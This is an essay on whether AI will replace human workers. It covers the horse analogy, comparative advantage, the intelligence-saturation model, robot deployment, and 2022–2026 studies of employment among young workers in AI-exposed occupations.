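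According to Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms. The combustion engine had replaced horses in nearly all their work, which canals and railways had not done.

*Learning more from horse employment history* explains why comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or carry 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or carry 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of freight and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. Each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to carry 10 more ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer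 does better without the horse.

Costs other than feed helped make horses too expensive. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread, but shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's own time did not become cheaper in the same way. Smith adds that stables took up valuable urban land. Housing and care could similarly make human workers too expensive, even if AI made food and manufactured goods very cheap.

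In a discussion below the essay, its author sketches a model in which people can keep their jobs indefinitely if the technology that helps them work improves fast enough. If that technology improves by 1% or 2% a year while full automation improves by more than 10%, human labour eventually becomes obsolete. Developers and governments can influence the outcome because it depends on which kind of technology improves faster.

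So far Leontief's prediction has not come true for people. US unemployment passed 10% in 1982 but has generally stayed well below that since, and inflation-adjusted median wages have not fallen. However, horses also did well for most of the nineteenth century, so a good record does not prove that people are safe from machines that can replace them in everything.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses*, argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital, and that they are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise and trade with it. A commenter replies with the same objection raised to Smith's doctor example, that the number of AI systems has no fixed limit. For the cost of a person's wage, an employer could run a new AI system that does the job much better.

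Unlike horses, people also own property and vote, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses* that people can choose not to become economically irrelevant. But ownership and votes protect people's incomes rather than their wages, so they answer Leontief only if it doesn't matter whether income comes from work.

*You are not a horse* argues that the demand for human labour will not disappear, because people will spend the money they save on cheap AI services on other things. As an extreme case, it supposes that 85% of spending goes to work done by AI and the other 15% to services such as elder care and live performance, in which human labour accounts for at least 30% of the value. Labour would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all income.

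Labour now receives around 60% of income, so the economy would have to grow about 13-fold for workers to earn the same total as today. At 10% growth a year, the lower of two rates that Smith imagines for an economy with advanced AI, that would take about 27 years. *You are not a horse* is right that pay can rise while labour's share shrinks, but only if AI produces extraordinary growth.

### Less able people among abler ones

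People already live alongside others who are better than them at almost every kind of work. Smith notes that someone in the developed world is probably worse than you at every job skill and still earns a decent living.

The Survey of Adult Skills, which tests adults' reading and arithmetic, supports this. It is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the first round, carried out mainly in 2011 and 2012, adults with the lowest literacy scores were more than twice as likely to be unemployed as those with the highest. Yet more than half of the low scorers had jobs, and their median hourly wage was about five eighths that of the highest scorers. Some low scorers took the test in a second language, so a low score does not always mean low ability.

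Employers can't simply hire more of the ablest people, because such people are limited in number and in working hours. Training another surgeon takes decades, and surgeons expect high pay. Employers therefore give less able people the work they can do, as in Smith's story of the typist. The gap in output between people is also modest. A low scorer who produces five eighths as much as a high scorer can easily earn enough to live on in a rich country, unlike someone competing with a machine that does a hundred times as much for a few cents.

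### American mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Less able workers do worse when more able ones arrive and the number of jobs does not grow. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied such a case in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Soviet mathematicians had worked largely in isolation from the West and were especially strong in certain fields. After the Soviet Union broke up, more than a thousand emigrated, and about a third of those settled in the United States.

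Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians in fields where the Soviets were strong with those in fields where the Soviets were weaker. Americans whose work overlapped most with the Soviets' published less after 1992 and produced fewer exceptionally influential papers. They were also more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or to stop publishing. The Soviet newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss, but there was no sign that American mathematics as a whole grew much.

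A few hundred people could have this effect because universities had limited posts and journals had limited pages. In Barnett's terms, labour increased and the capital it worked with did not. If universities had expanded as fast as the supply of mathematicians, the newcomers might have displaced far fewer people. Many of the Americans moved to a worse post or did less research, but the study did not find that they became unemployable. Their losses were closer to a pay cut than to the replacement of horses by machines.

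Developers can copy AI systems, unlike able colleagues or Soviet émigrés. A firm that has hired the best available engineer must give the remaining work to someone else, but a firm with a good AI engineer can run another copy for the cost of the compute. The Soviet émigrés arrived once, in limited numbers, and each needed a salary. An American who lost out to them could move to a field or occupation that few of them had entered. If a machine can do every kind of work for less than a person needs to live on, its owners can run more copies in any occupation people move into.

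## How much extra intelligence can add to production

Machines that can do every kind of work are an extreme case. The AI systems of 2026 work mostly with information. If they took over every cognitive task but could not cook, build or nurse, the people they displaced would have to find physical work. Those workers' pay would depend on how much the extra intelligence added to the value of that work.

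Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, a labour economist, wanted to explain why AI researchers often expect explosive growth while economists expect modest growth. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), they use a model to argue that if the physical side of the economy does not grow, each addition of intelligence raises output by less than the one before. They call this intelligence saturation. In a shorter article, *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they compare it to batting in baseball, where a perfect brain would still miss some balls because some are out of reach and others move too fast.

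### Two kinds of work

The model divides the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers cognitive tasks, and a physical sector, which covers any task that requires a body or someone's presence. Surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court therefore count as physical, however much thought they take.

Both sectors employ people, and each has its own kind of capital. The physical sector uses machines, vehicles and buildings. The intelligence sector uses AI, measured as computing power multiplied by how fully it is used and how efficient the algorithms are. AI easily replaces workers in intelligence tasks, but Kording and Marinescu assume that physical production mostly requires both machines and people. Workers can move freely between the sectors, so they earn the same wage in both. When AI takes over some intelligence tasks, people move into physical work until wages are equal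 again.

The two sectors' outputs, P for physical and I for intelligence, combine into total output Y:

Y = (αP^ρ + (1 − α)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much physical output matters, and ρ sets how easily one output can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, which Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated for software development, is 1/(1 − ρ). The two outputs are substitutes when ρ is positive and complements when it is negative, in which case an economy short of one gains little from more of the other.

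Suppose α is 0.5 and physical output stays at 1. The table compares ρ = −1 with ρ = 0.5.

| Intelligence output (I) | Total output if ρ = −1 | Total output if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

If intelligence and the other inputs to production are complements, ten times as much intelligence raises output by 82%, and further increases can at most double the original output. But if they are substitutes, there is no limit to how much extra intelligence can raise output.

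The gains can be large even if production saturates. The ceiling is P multiplied by α^(1/ρ), so it depends heavily on α, the weight of physical output. Kording and Marinescu's main case sets α to 0.2 and ρ to −0.67, which puts the ceiling at about 11 times the starting output if both outputs start at 1.

The ceiling also rises whenever physical output does. If P and I both grow tenfold, so does Y, whatever ρ is. Saturation limits growth only while the physical side lags behind. It has always grown slowly compared with computing. Kording and Marinescu report that US capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, doubling about every 21 years.

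### Why wages can rise and then fall

Automation affects wages in two ways. More intelligence output makes physical workers more valuable, for example when AI plans a restaurant's purchases and marketing so well that the same cooks and waiters can serve more people. But displaced workers crowd into physical jobs, where more people have to share the same kitchens, trucks and building sites, so each of them adds less.

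In the main case, the wage is proportional to the ratio of total output to the share of people in physical work, with that ratio raised to the power of 1.67. If automation first raises output by 80% while the share goes from 30% to 45%, the wage rises by about 36%, because output has grown by more than the share. If further automation then raises output by another 60% but doubles the share to 90%, the wage falls by 31%. Output has then almost tripled, but the wage is about 7% lower than at the start.

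In the main case, automation can lower wages only if it pushes a larger share of people into physical work, so a rise in that share would be a useful early warning that wages could fall.

Kording and Marinescu simulated AI taking over more and more intelligence tasks. When AI and physical capital stayed fixed, wages rose and then fell. Doubling the physical capital made the early rise steeper and the peak higher. They then let AI grow while it automated all intelligence tasks over five years. When AI capital doubled every six months, about a thousandfold increase overall, wages rose quickly and levelled off. When it doubled every two years, wages rose more slowly but did not fall. At that same rate, but with the two outputs as substitutes (ρ = 0.25), wages fell before automation was complete and then grew slowly without limit.

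An economy in which virtual services easily replace physical ones produces more, but it is worse for workers during the transition. If a video course is as good as a teacher in a classroom, an office worker who loses their job to AI and retrains as a teacher has to compete with AI again.

### Which numbers come from data

Some of the model's parameters come from research and others are guesses.

| Parameter | Value | Basis |
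|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in physical jobs at the start | 30% | US survey of job requirements |
| Ease of replacing workers with machines in physical work | Elasticity 0.6 | Estimates for US manufacturing |
| Ease of replacing workers with AI in intelligence tasks | Elasticity 2.2 | Borrowed from estimates for similar goods |
| Returns to scale in the intelligence sector | 0.94 | Estimates for professional services |
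| Ease of replacing physical output with intelligence output | Elasticity 0.6 | Borrowed from capital and labour in manufacturing |
| Physical capital per physical worker | 4.6 | Taken from another economic model |
| Weight of physical output in the economy | 0.2 | Chosen to produce a rise and fall in wages |
| Weight of capital in physical work | 0.7 | Chosen to produce a rise and fall in wages |
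| Amount of AI | 9 | Chosen so that AI is abundant |

The rise and fall in wages is therefore only an illustration, and Kording and Marinescu say in their shorter article that it "isn't a prediction". If physical output has a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.2, wages rise throughout. The elasticity between the two sectors matters as much, and nobody has measured it directly. At an elasticity of 0.5, wages end up higher than before automation, and at 0.9 they end up far lower.

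The model also assumes that all workers are identical and can change jobs without difficulty. In reality, a 55-year-old translator cannot easily become a roofer, and Kording and Marinescu cite studies showing that people who lose their jobs often suffer lasting pay cuts. The average wage could rise even as many displaced workers earn less.

### Evidence from able people and from research

As evidence for saturation, Kording and Marinescu cite the plateau in ability among Sweden's top earners and a long-running study of children with IQs above 140. Lewis Terman, the psychologist who ran the study, found that the children did reasonably well as adults but were not all great successes. Two children rejected from the study because their scores were too low later won Nobel Prizes.

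This is weak evidence, because any imperfect correlation produces such cases, even if every extra point of ability is worth as much as the last. In the four American and British cohorts, the benefits of ability showed no sign of levelling off. All these studies compare people with other people, so they cannot show what would happen if an economy had a thousand times as much intelligence as it has now, which is the question the model is meant to answer.

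Research provides a better test, because the amount of intelligence devoted to it has increased greatly. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that in computer chips, agriculture and medicine, the number of researchers keeps rising while research productivity, the growth each researcher generates, keeps falling. Kording and Marinescu put the overall decline in research productivity at 8% to 10% a year. At that rate, the number of researchers must double every seven or eight years to keep growth constant.

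These diminishing returns are not a ceiling, because growth continued as long as the number of researchers kept rising. If AI could do research, the supply of researchers might grow much faster than 10% a year and more than make up for the decline. The decline may also have nothing to do with a shortage of physical inputs. Kording and Marinescu suggest that researchers have already made the easiest discoveries.

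AI research is a good place to look for a physical limit, since it uses both thinking and computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily each can replace the other, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In its main analysis they are strong substitutes, so more thinking could speed up progress even without more computers. In a second analysis, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution near zero. Because the same data support both results, it is hard to have much confidence in a figure for the whole economy.

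Economic history supports the idea of complements more strongly. Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the O-ring idea to the whole economy, so that output depends most on the tasks that improve slowest, which they call weak links. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any new tasks, the combined productivity of workers and capital in US businesses would have grown 87% less by 2023. Better machines at the same tasks added little, because the other tasks held output back. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's research tool to determine when machines took over each task, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

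In simulations of the future, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines have taken over the last weak links.

Weak links can be mental as well as physical. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers, which can invert a matrix very quickly, while people still decide which calculation is worth doing. Saturation could therefore set in before AI has taken over all cognitive tasks. But better AI can remove mental weak links more easily than it can remove a shortage of factories.

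### Robots and the physical limit

A reader of Kording and Marinescu's shorter article commented that intelligence can design robots and the factories to build them. If so, extra intelligence would increase the physical output that is supposed to limit how much it can add to production.

Kording and Marinescu expect robots to improve slowly. They report that the average inflation-adjusted price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, although the last years of that series appear to be a forecast. The price fell by about 5% a year, while the price of having AI do a given task has been halving roughly every six months. If robots did replace people in much physical work, Kording and Marinescu would instead divide tasks into a human domain, which people still do, and a machine domain of everything else. The model would work as before, but the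 human domain might be small. They think machines are unlikely to replace all labour, because complex robots are expensive and regulation could make them more so.

The number of robots in use is still growing at an ordinary industrial pace. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate the number would double in about eight years. Most of these robots repeat preprogrammed movements.

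Humanoid robots are meant to be more flexible, and sales have grown quickly from a very low base. According to the industry site HumanoidMegaHub, the market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and other public places, where robots may be used partly to attract visitors. In factories, people are still faster, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

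Homes are harder for robots than factories because every home is different. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a test in which humanoids from the robot maker Figure had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had never been in. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Even with that data, the robots failed almost half the time, so they can't yet replace a cleaner.

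Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that the physical limit would disappear soon after AI could do all the cognitive work that people do. Binder reasons that doing every remote job would require skills such as spatial reasoning and real-time control, and that an AI with those skills could also operate a robot. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think. Machines steered remotely by people can already perform surgery and handle radioactive material.

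Binder expects humanoid robots to cost tens of thousands of dollars each once factories make as many of them as cars. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Binder estimates how fast such an economy could grow using the 2017 US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. If robots did all the labour, and the economy used its output to build more factories, machines and robots, physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Today people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, because more factories would be useless without more workers to run them.

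These tables assume that industries need their inputs in fixed proportions, which makes the inputs even stronger complements than in Kording and Marinescu's model. Binder still gets explosive growth, because an economy that makes its own robots can increase all its inputs together. So the disagreement is mostly about whether machines can make more of everything that physical production needs, not about the value of ρ.

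Binder also considers a case where people still have to do one task in 20. The workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of labour. Binder thinks someone would have found a way to automate the last task by then. Mining is only about 1% of output, so raw materials would not stop growth either, although cheap oil would run out. Regulation could slow the process, but any country that allowed the robots would become much richer than its neighbours.

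The argument is weakest at its starting point, because the tables show how much steel or electricity an industry buys but not whether a robot can do the work. Binder assumes that AI can match people at all cognitive work, and wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to this. Even with such an AI, Binder expects total output to take several years to double, because there are few robots at first and the machine tools needed to build more are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. More people might work in factories during this boom, so wages could hold up for a while before robots replaced the workers.

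Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, also expects robots to spread more slowly than AI. Software can run in millions of copies as soon as it exists, but factories would need years to build millions of robots. In the meantime, AI could direct human workers. Its rough guess is that more productive workers, better-run organisations and more people in manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. The largest part is a threefold gain from better management, which assumes that today's firms waste most of their physical capacity. In Kording and Marinescu's terms, the tenfold figure is a guess that the economy is still far below its ceiling.

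### Productivity so far

AI's effects on the productivity of whole economies are still small. Kording and Marinescu cite a Danish study in which workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, and a 2024 US survey in which reported time savings came to 1.4% across all workers. Both came before the AI agents of 2026. Computers and software added no more than one percentage point a year to growth in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computing power was doubling about every two years.

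More recent figures are similar. In November, Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that signs of higher productivity from AI are visible "if you squint", but are "debatable and not large". The effect of building data centres is easier to see. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman estimates that it has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom. These gains come from spending rather than from workers producing more per hour. They are small because about three quarters of the extra investment went on imports, which do not count towards GDP.

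In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, mostly finished in June 2026, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) spread. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

Saturation would produce small gains, but so would slow adoption. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. In an interview reported by Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use AI. Most have not yet adopted it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot.

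Furman therefore expects the gains to grow even if the models stop improving, with productivity growth rising from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, but not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. After ten years, an hour of work would produce 16% more at 1.5% annual growth, 28% more at 2.5% and 159% more at 10%.

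## What has happened to employment so far

AI could add little to national productivity and still eliminate some people's jobs, so economists have also looked for its effects on employment. By late 2026 they had found no widespread job loss in the United States or Denmark. But young Americans were finding it harder to enter occupations whose tasks AI can do, and economists disagreed about how much of this AI had caused.

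### How researchers look for an effect

Employers seldom have to explain why they hire fewer people, so researchers infer AI's effect by comparing occupations. They rank occupations by AI exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks current AI systems can do or help with. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) produced one widely used ranking by having OpenAI's GPT-4 rate tasks from a US government database of occupations. Other rankings use records of what people ask chatbots to do. Software developers, customer-service staff and bookkeepers rank high, and construction workers and cleaners rank low. A highly exposed job isn't necessarily in danger, because AI may only make workers more productive.

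Researchers then compare how employment has changed in more and less exposed occupations since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Suppose employment grew by 6% in the least exposed occupations and 2% in the most exposed. The gap of four percentage points estimates AI's effect only if employment in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

That is doubtful because other changes affected the same office jobs at about the same time. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and firms hire less when borrowing costs more. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work may also have made firms less willing to hire beginners, who learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues.

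### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most widely discussed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which first appeared in August 2025 and was revised a year later. The paper uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. Its sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

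| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | Up 6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | Up 4% |
| Aged 22 to 25, all occupations | Down 2% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | Up 10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | Down 11% |
| Aged 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | Up about 10% |

The first two rows show no economy-wide loss of jobs. Among the youngest workers, however, employment in exposed occupations fell from 100 to 89. If it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed occupations, it would have risen to 110. The fall left it 19% below that level. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

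Earlier versions of the study reported a shortfall of 13% and then 16%, by comparing workers within the same firm. The new figure comes from a simpler calculation, which would have given 15% for July 2025, so the gap grew by four points in eleven months.

Firms have mostly produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. Since 2022 the rate at which workers leave their jobs has fallen, and among young workers it has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. People also leave the young group when they turn 26, so it shrinks without layoffs if firms do not replace them. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research from California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

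In November 2022, the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25. An 11% fall in employment in those groups took about six points off the age group's total employment, but growth in other occupations added back about four.

Base pay has hardly changed with exposure to AI, even among new recruits. But the payroll data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which are largest in the best-paid exposed jobs. They also don't cover what happens to graduates who fail to get an exposed job and take a worse one.

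*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, groups graduates by what they studied, so it includes those who don't get jobs in AI-exposed occupations. Among those with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Graduates' earnings can fall even if the exposed jobs pay as well as before, if fewer graduates get them.

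### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

*Looking for the Ladder*, from the American policy organisation EIG, attributes the young workers' difficulties to the sharpest rise in interest rates in four decades. Vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year, mostly before ChatGPT was released. A fall in vacancies reduces employment later, as people leave and employers don't replace them.

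Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation and others. They calculated how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in each occupation, then adjusted for features of the occupation that might explain the change. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using data from firms whose records go back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Growth in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed |
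|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points lower |
| Remote work | 15.2 points lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points lower |
| All three | 8.0 points lower |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference, partly because some of the occupations most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, have little exposure to AI. This does not fully answer EIG, because the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. A better reply is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

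Remote work explains little in these data, but another research team, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that accounting for it considerably weakened the link with AI. Remote work and AI exposure are hard to separate because nearly all jobs that people can do from home have some exposure to AI.

Adjusting for education halves the estimate, from 18 points to 9, and makes it only borderline statistically significant. With all three adjustments, chance could easily explain what remains. Pupils and students lost a lot of learning during the pandemic, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared and hired fewer of them, regardless of AI. In that case 9 points is the better estimate. But AI may replace exactly the knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect and 18 points is better. Brynjolfsson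 and colleagues treat the two figures as a range.

Part of the decline in exposed occupations reversed a pandemic boom. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and then fell by about 30. This relative level returned to normal in late 2022. If the decline had only reversed the boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years, by about another 17 points.

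Census Bureau data support part of this account. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used these data by industry and found that, in most sectors of the economy, the more exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers. Hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's launch, which fits an effect of AI but is also a little suspicious, because firms had had no time to reorganise their work around the new tool. Some of Tucker's estimates also show employment and hiring changing course around the start of the pandemic.

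The payroll figures may also exaggerate the national gap. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and young people whom large firms do not hire may find similar jobs at small firms outside the sample. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

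The gap in professional, information and financial services was similar in the two sources, at 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. The sources differ mainly on education, health and public administration, where exposed workers did slightly worse than others in the payroll data but much better in the survey. In 2024 the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey, which accounts for some of the difference.

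In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. They add that their estimates of changes within firms have become more sensitive to technical choices since they improved their data, though the overall pattern did not change.

### Studies that find little or nothing

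Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face the highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this with the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer enrolled, and focused on June, July and August. Graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so they need to be compared with earlier summers.

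Unemployment among these graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also calculated a rate that included graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't looking. This rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not rise significantly in 2026 either. They did find some evidence linking graduates' unemployment in 2026 to occupations that suit remote work.

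The study is good evidence against a sudden crisis but weaker evidence against a gradual one, because it compares 2026 with the four previous years, and the gap in the payroll data had been growing for most of that time. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a warehouse job also counts as employed.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports on the first analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, which in October 2025 measured how the mix of occupations across the whole workforce had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the occupations most exposed to it should have fallen, but the shares in occupations with high, medium and low exposure had hardly changed. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's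 update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment.

In Denmark, researchers can find out which workers use AI, as well as which could use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations about chatbots and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers said chatbots made them more productive. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, for individual workers or workplaces, and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

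Danish employers had reorganised work instead. People were writing with chatbots, checking the output and fitting the chatbots into other systems. Those who used chatbots were also moving into higher-paying occupations where chatbots are more useful, but too few had moved to change average earnings.

The Danish results are hard to reconcile with the American payroll data. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found no effect in early-career jobs or at workplaces that had invested heavily in AI. If those workplaces had stopped hiring beginners, this should have been visible in their total hours. Denmark may differ from the United States, or the effect may have come after 2024. But the American gap was already wide by then, which is a reason to suspect that AI did not cause all of it.

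### Missing white-collar jobs

Newer American studies cover workers of all ages. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that a former US commerce secretary helped found, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019 (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

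The fall of 700,000 jobs, about 2%, is a count, but the 1.5 million shortfall depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. If white-collar jobs would have grown about two thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 than before, for any reason, there is no shortfall. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI. It also found that in the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but had hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

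Kaymak (2026), an economist at one of the US Federal Reserve's regional banks, found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations take longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs any faster than others.

The Dallas Fed gave a slightly different account in January 2026. It attributed the lower employment of young people in exposed occupations mostly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the workforce, for example from university, rather than to layoffs or slower job-finding among the unemployed. In both accounts, layoffs are not the main cause. The accounts may otherwise differ because the Dallas Fed's covers employment while the other covers unemployment, or because the problem spread during 2026 from first-time job seekers to people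 looking for their next job.

In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) tried to estimate how much of the general slowdown in job-finding comes from AI. The chance of finding a job has fallen most for people who work steadily and whose occupations are highly exposed to AI, but this group is too small to account for most of the national decline. Less exposed workers account for about half of the decline since mid-2023. Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI exposure is an important factor but not the dominant one.

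### How the studies can disagree

Many of these results are compatible, because the studies measure different things in different people.

| Data | Who | Data end | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US payrolls | Ages 22 to 25, by occupation | June 2026 | Number employed | 19% shortfall in exposed occupations |
| US household survey | Graduates aged 22 to 25 | August 2026 | Unemployment | No significant rise |
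| US occupational mix | All workers | Autumn 2026 | Share in exposed occupations | No clear change |
| Danish records | Workers in 11 exposed occupations | December 2024 | Earnings and hours | No effect above 2% |
| US white-collar employment | All white-collar workers | 2026 | Number of jobs against the 2005–2019 trend | 1.5 million below trend |

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole 19% shortfall, it would have removed only about 1% of all jobs in the sample. A study of the whole workforce could easily miss a change of that size among ordinary economic fluctuations. The Yale result therefore does not refute the payroll study, though it does rule out a much larger change.

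Unemployment figures can also miss the effect because graduates who don't get exposed jobs may take other work or return to study. Suppose 100 graduates would normally get exposed jobs and firms now hire only 81 of them. If 12 of the other 19 take different work, 4 go back to university and 3 look for a job, employment in exposed occupations falls by 19% but only three more people are unemployed.

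These explanations do not resolve every conflict. The payroll data and the American Community Survey differ widely, even though they cover the same age group, occupations and years.

### Whether the losses fall where AI works alone

The replacement argument predicts losses in cognitive tasks that AI can do without a person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested a similar prediction using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, which distinguish conversations in which people hand over a task from those in which they work on it with Claude. The researchers compared occupations on both kinds of use and on total use.

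Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the use of AI to automate work. The gap was about 4 points for 26- to 30-year-olds and close to zero for the oldest workers. Collaborative use of AI made no clear difference to young workers, but workers in their forties did slightly better where it was more common. This pattern is the best evidence that AI is responsible for some of the losses, because interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it.

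But the test relied on Claude itself to classify the conversations, and those conversations may not represent how firms use AI. The comparison also did not adjust for education, the only factor whose inclusion halves the main estimate. Adjusting for education also removed the link between young people's losses and what Brynjolfsson and colleagues call codified knowledge, the kind people can learn from textbooks and written procedures.

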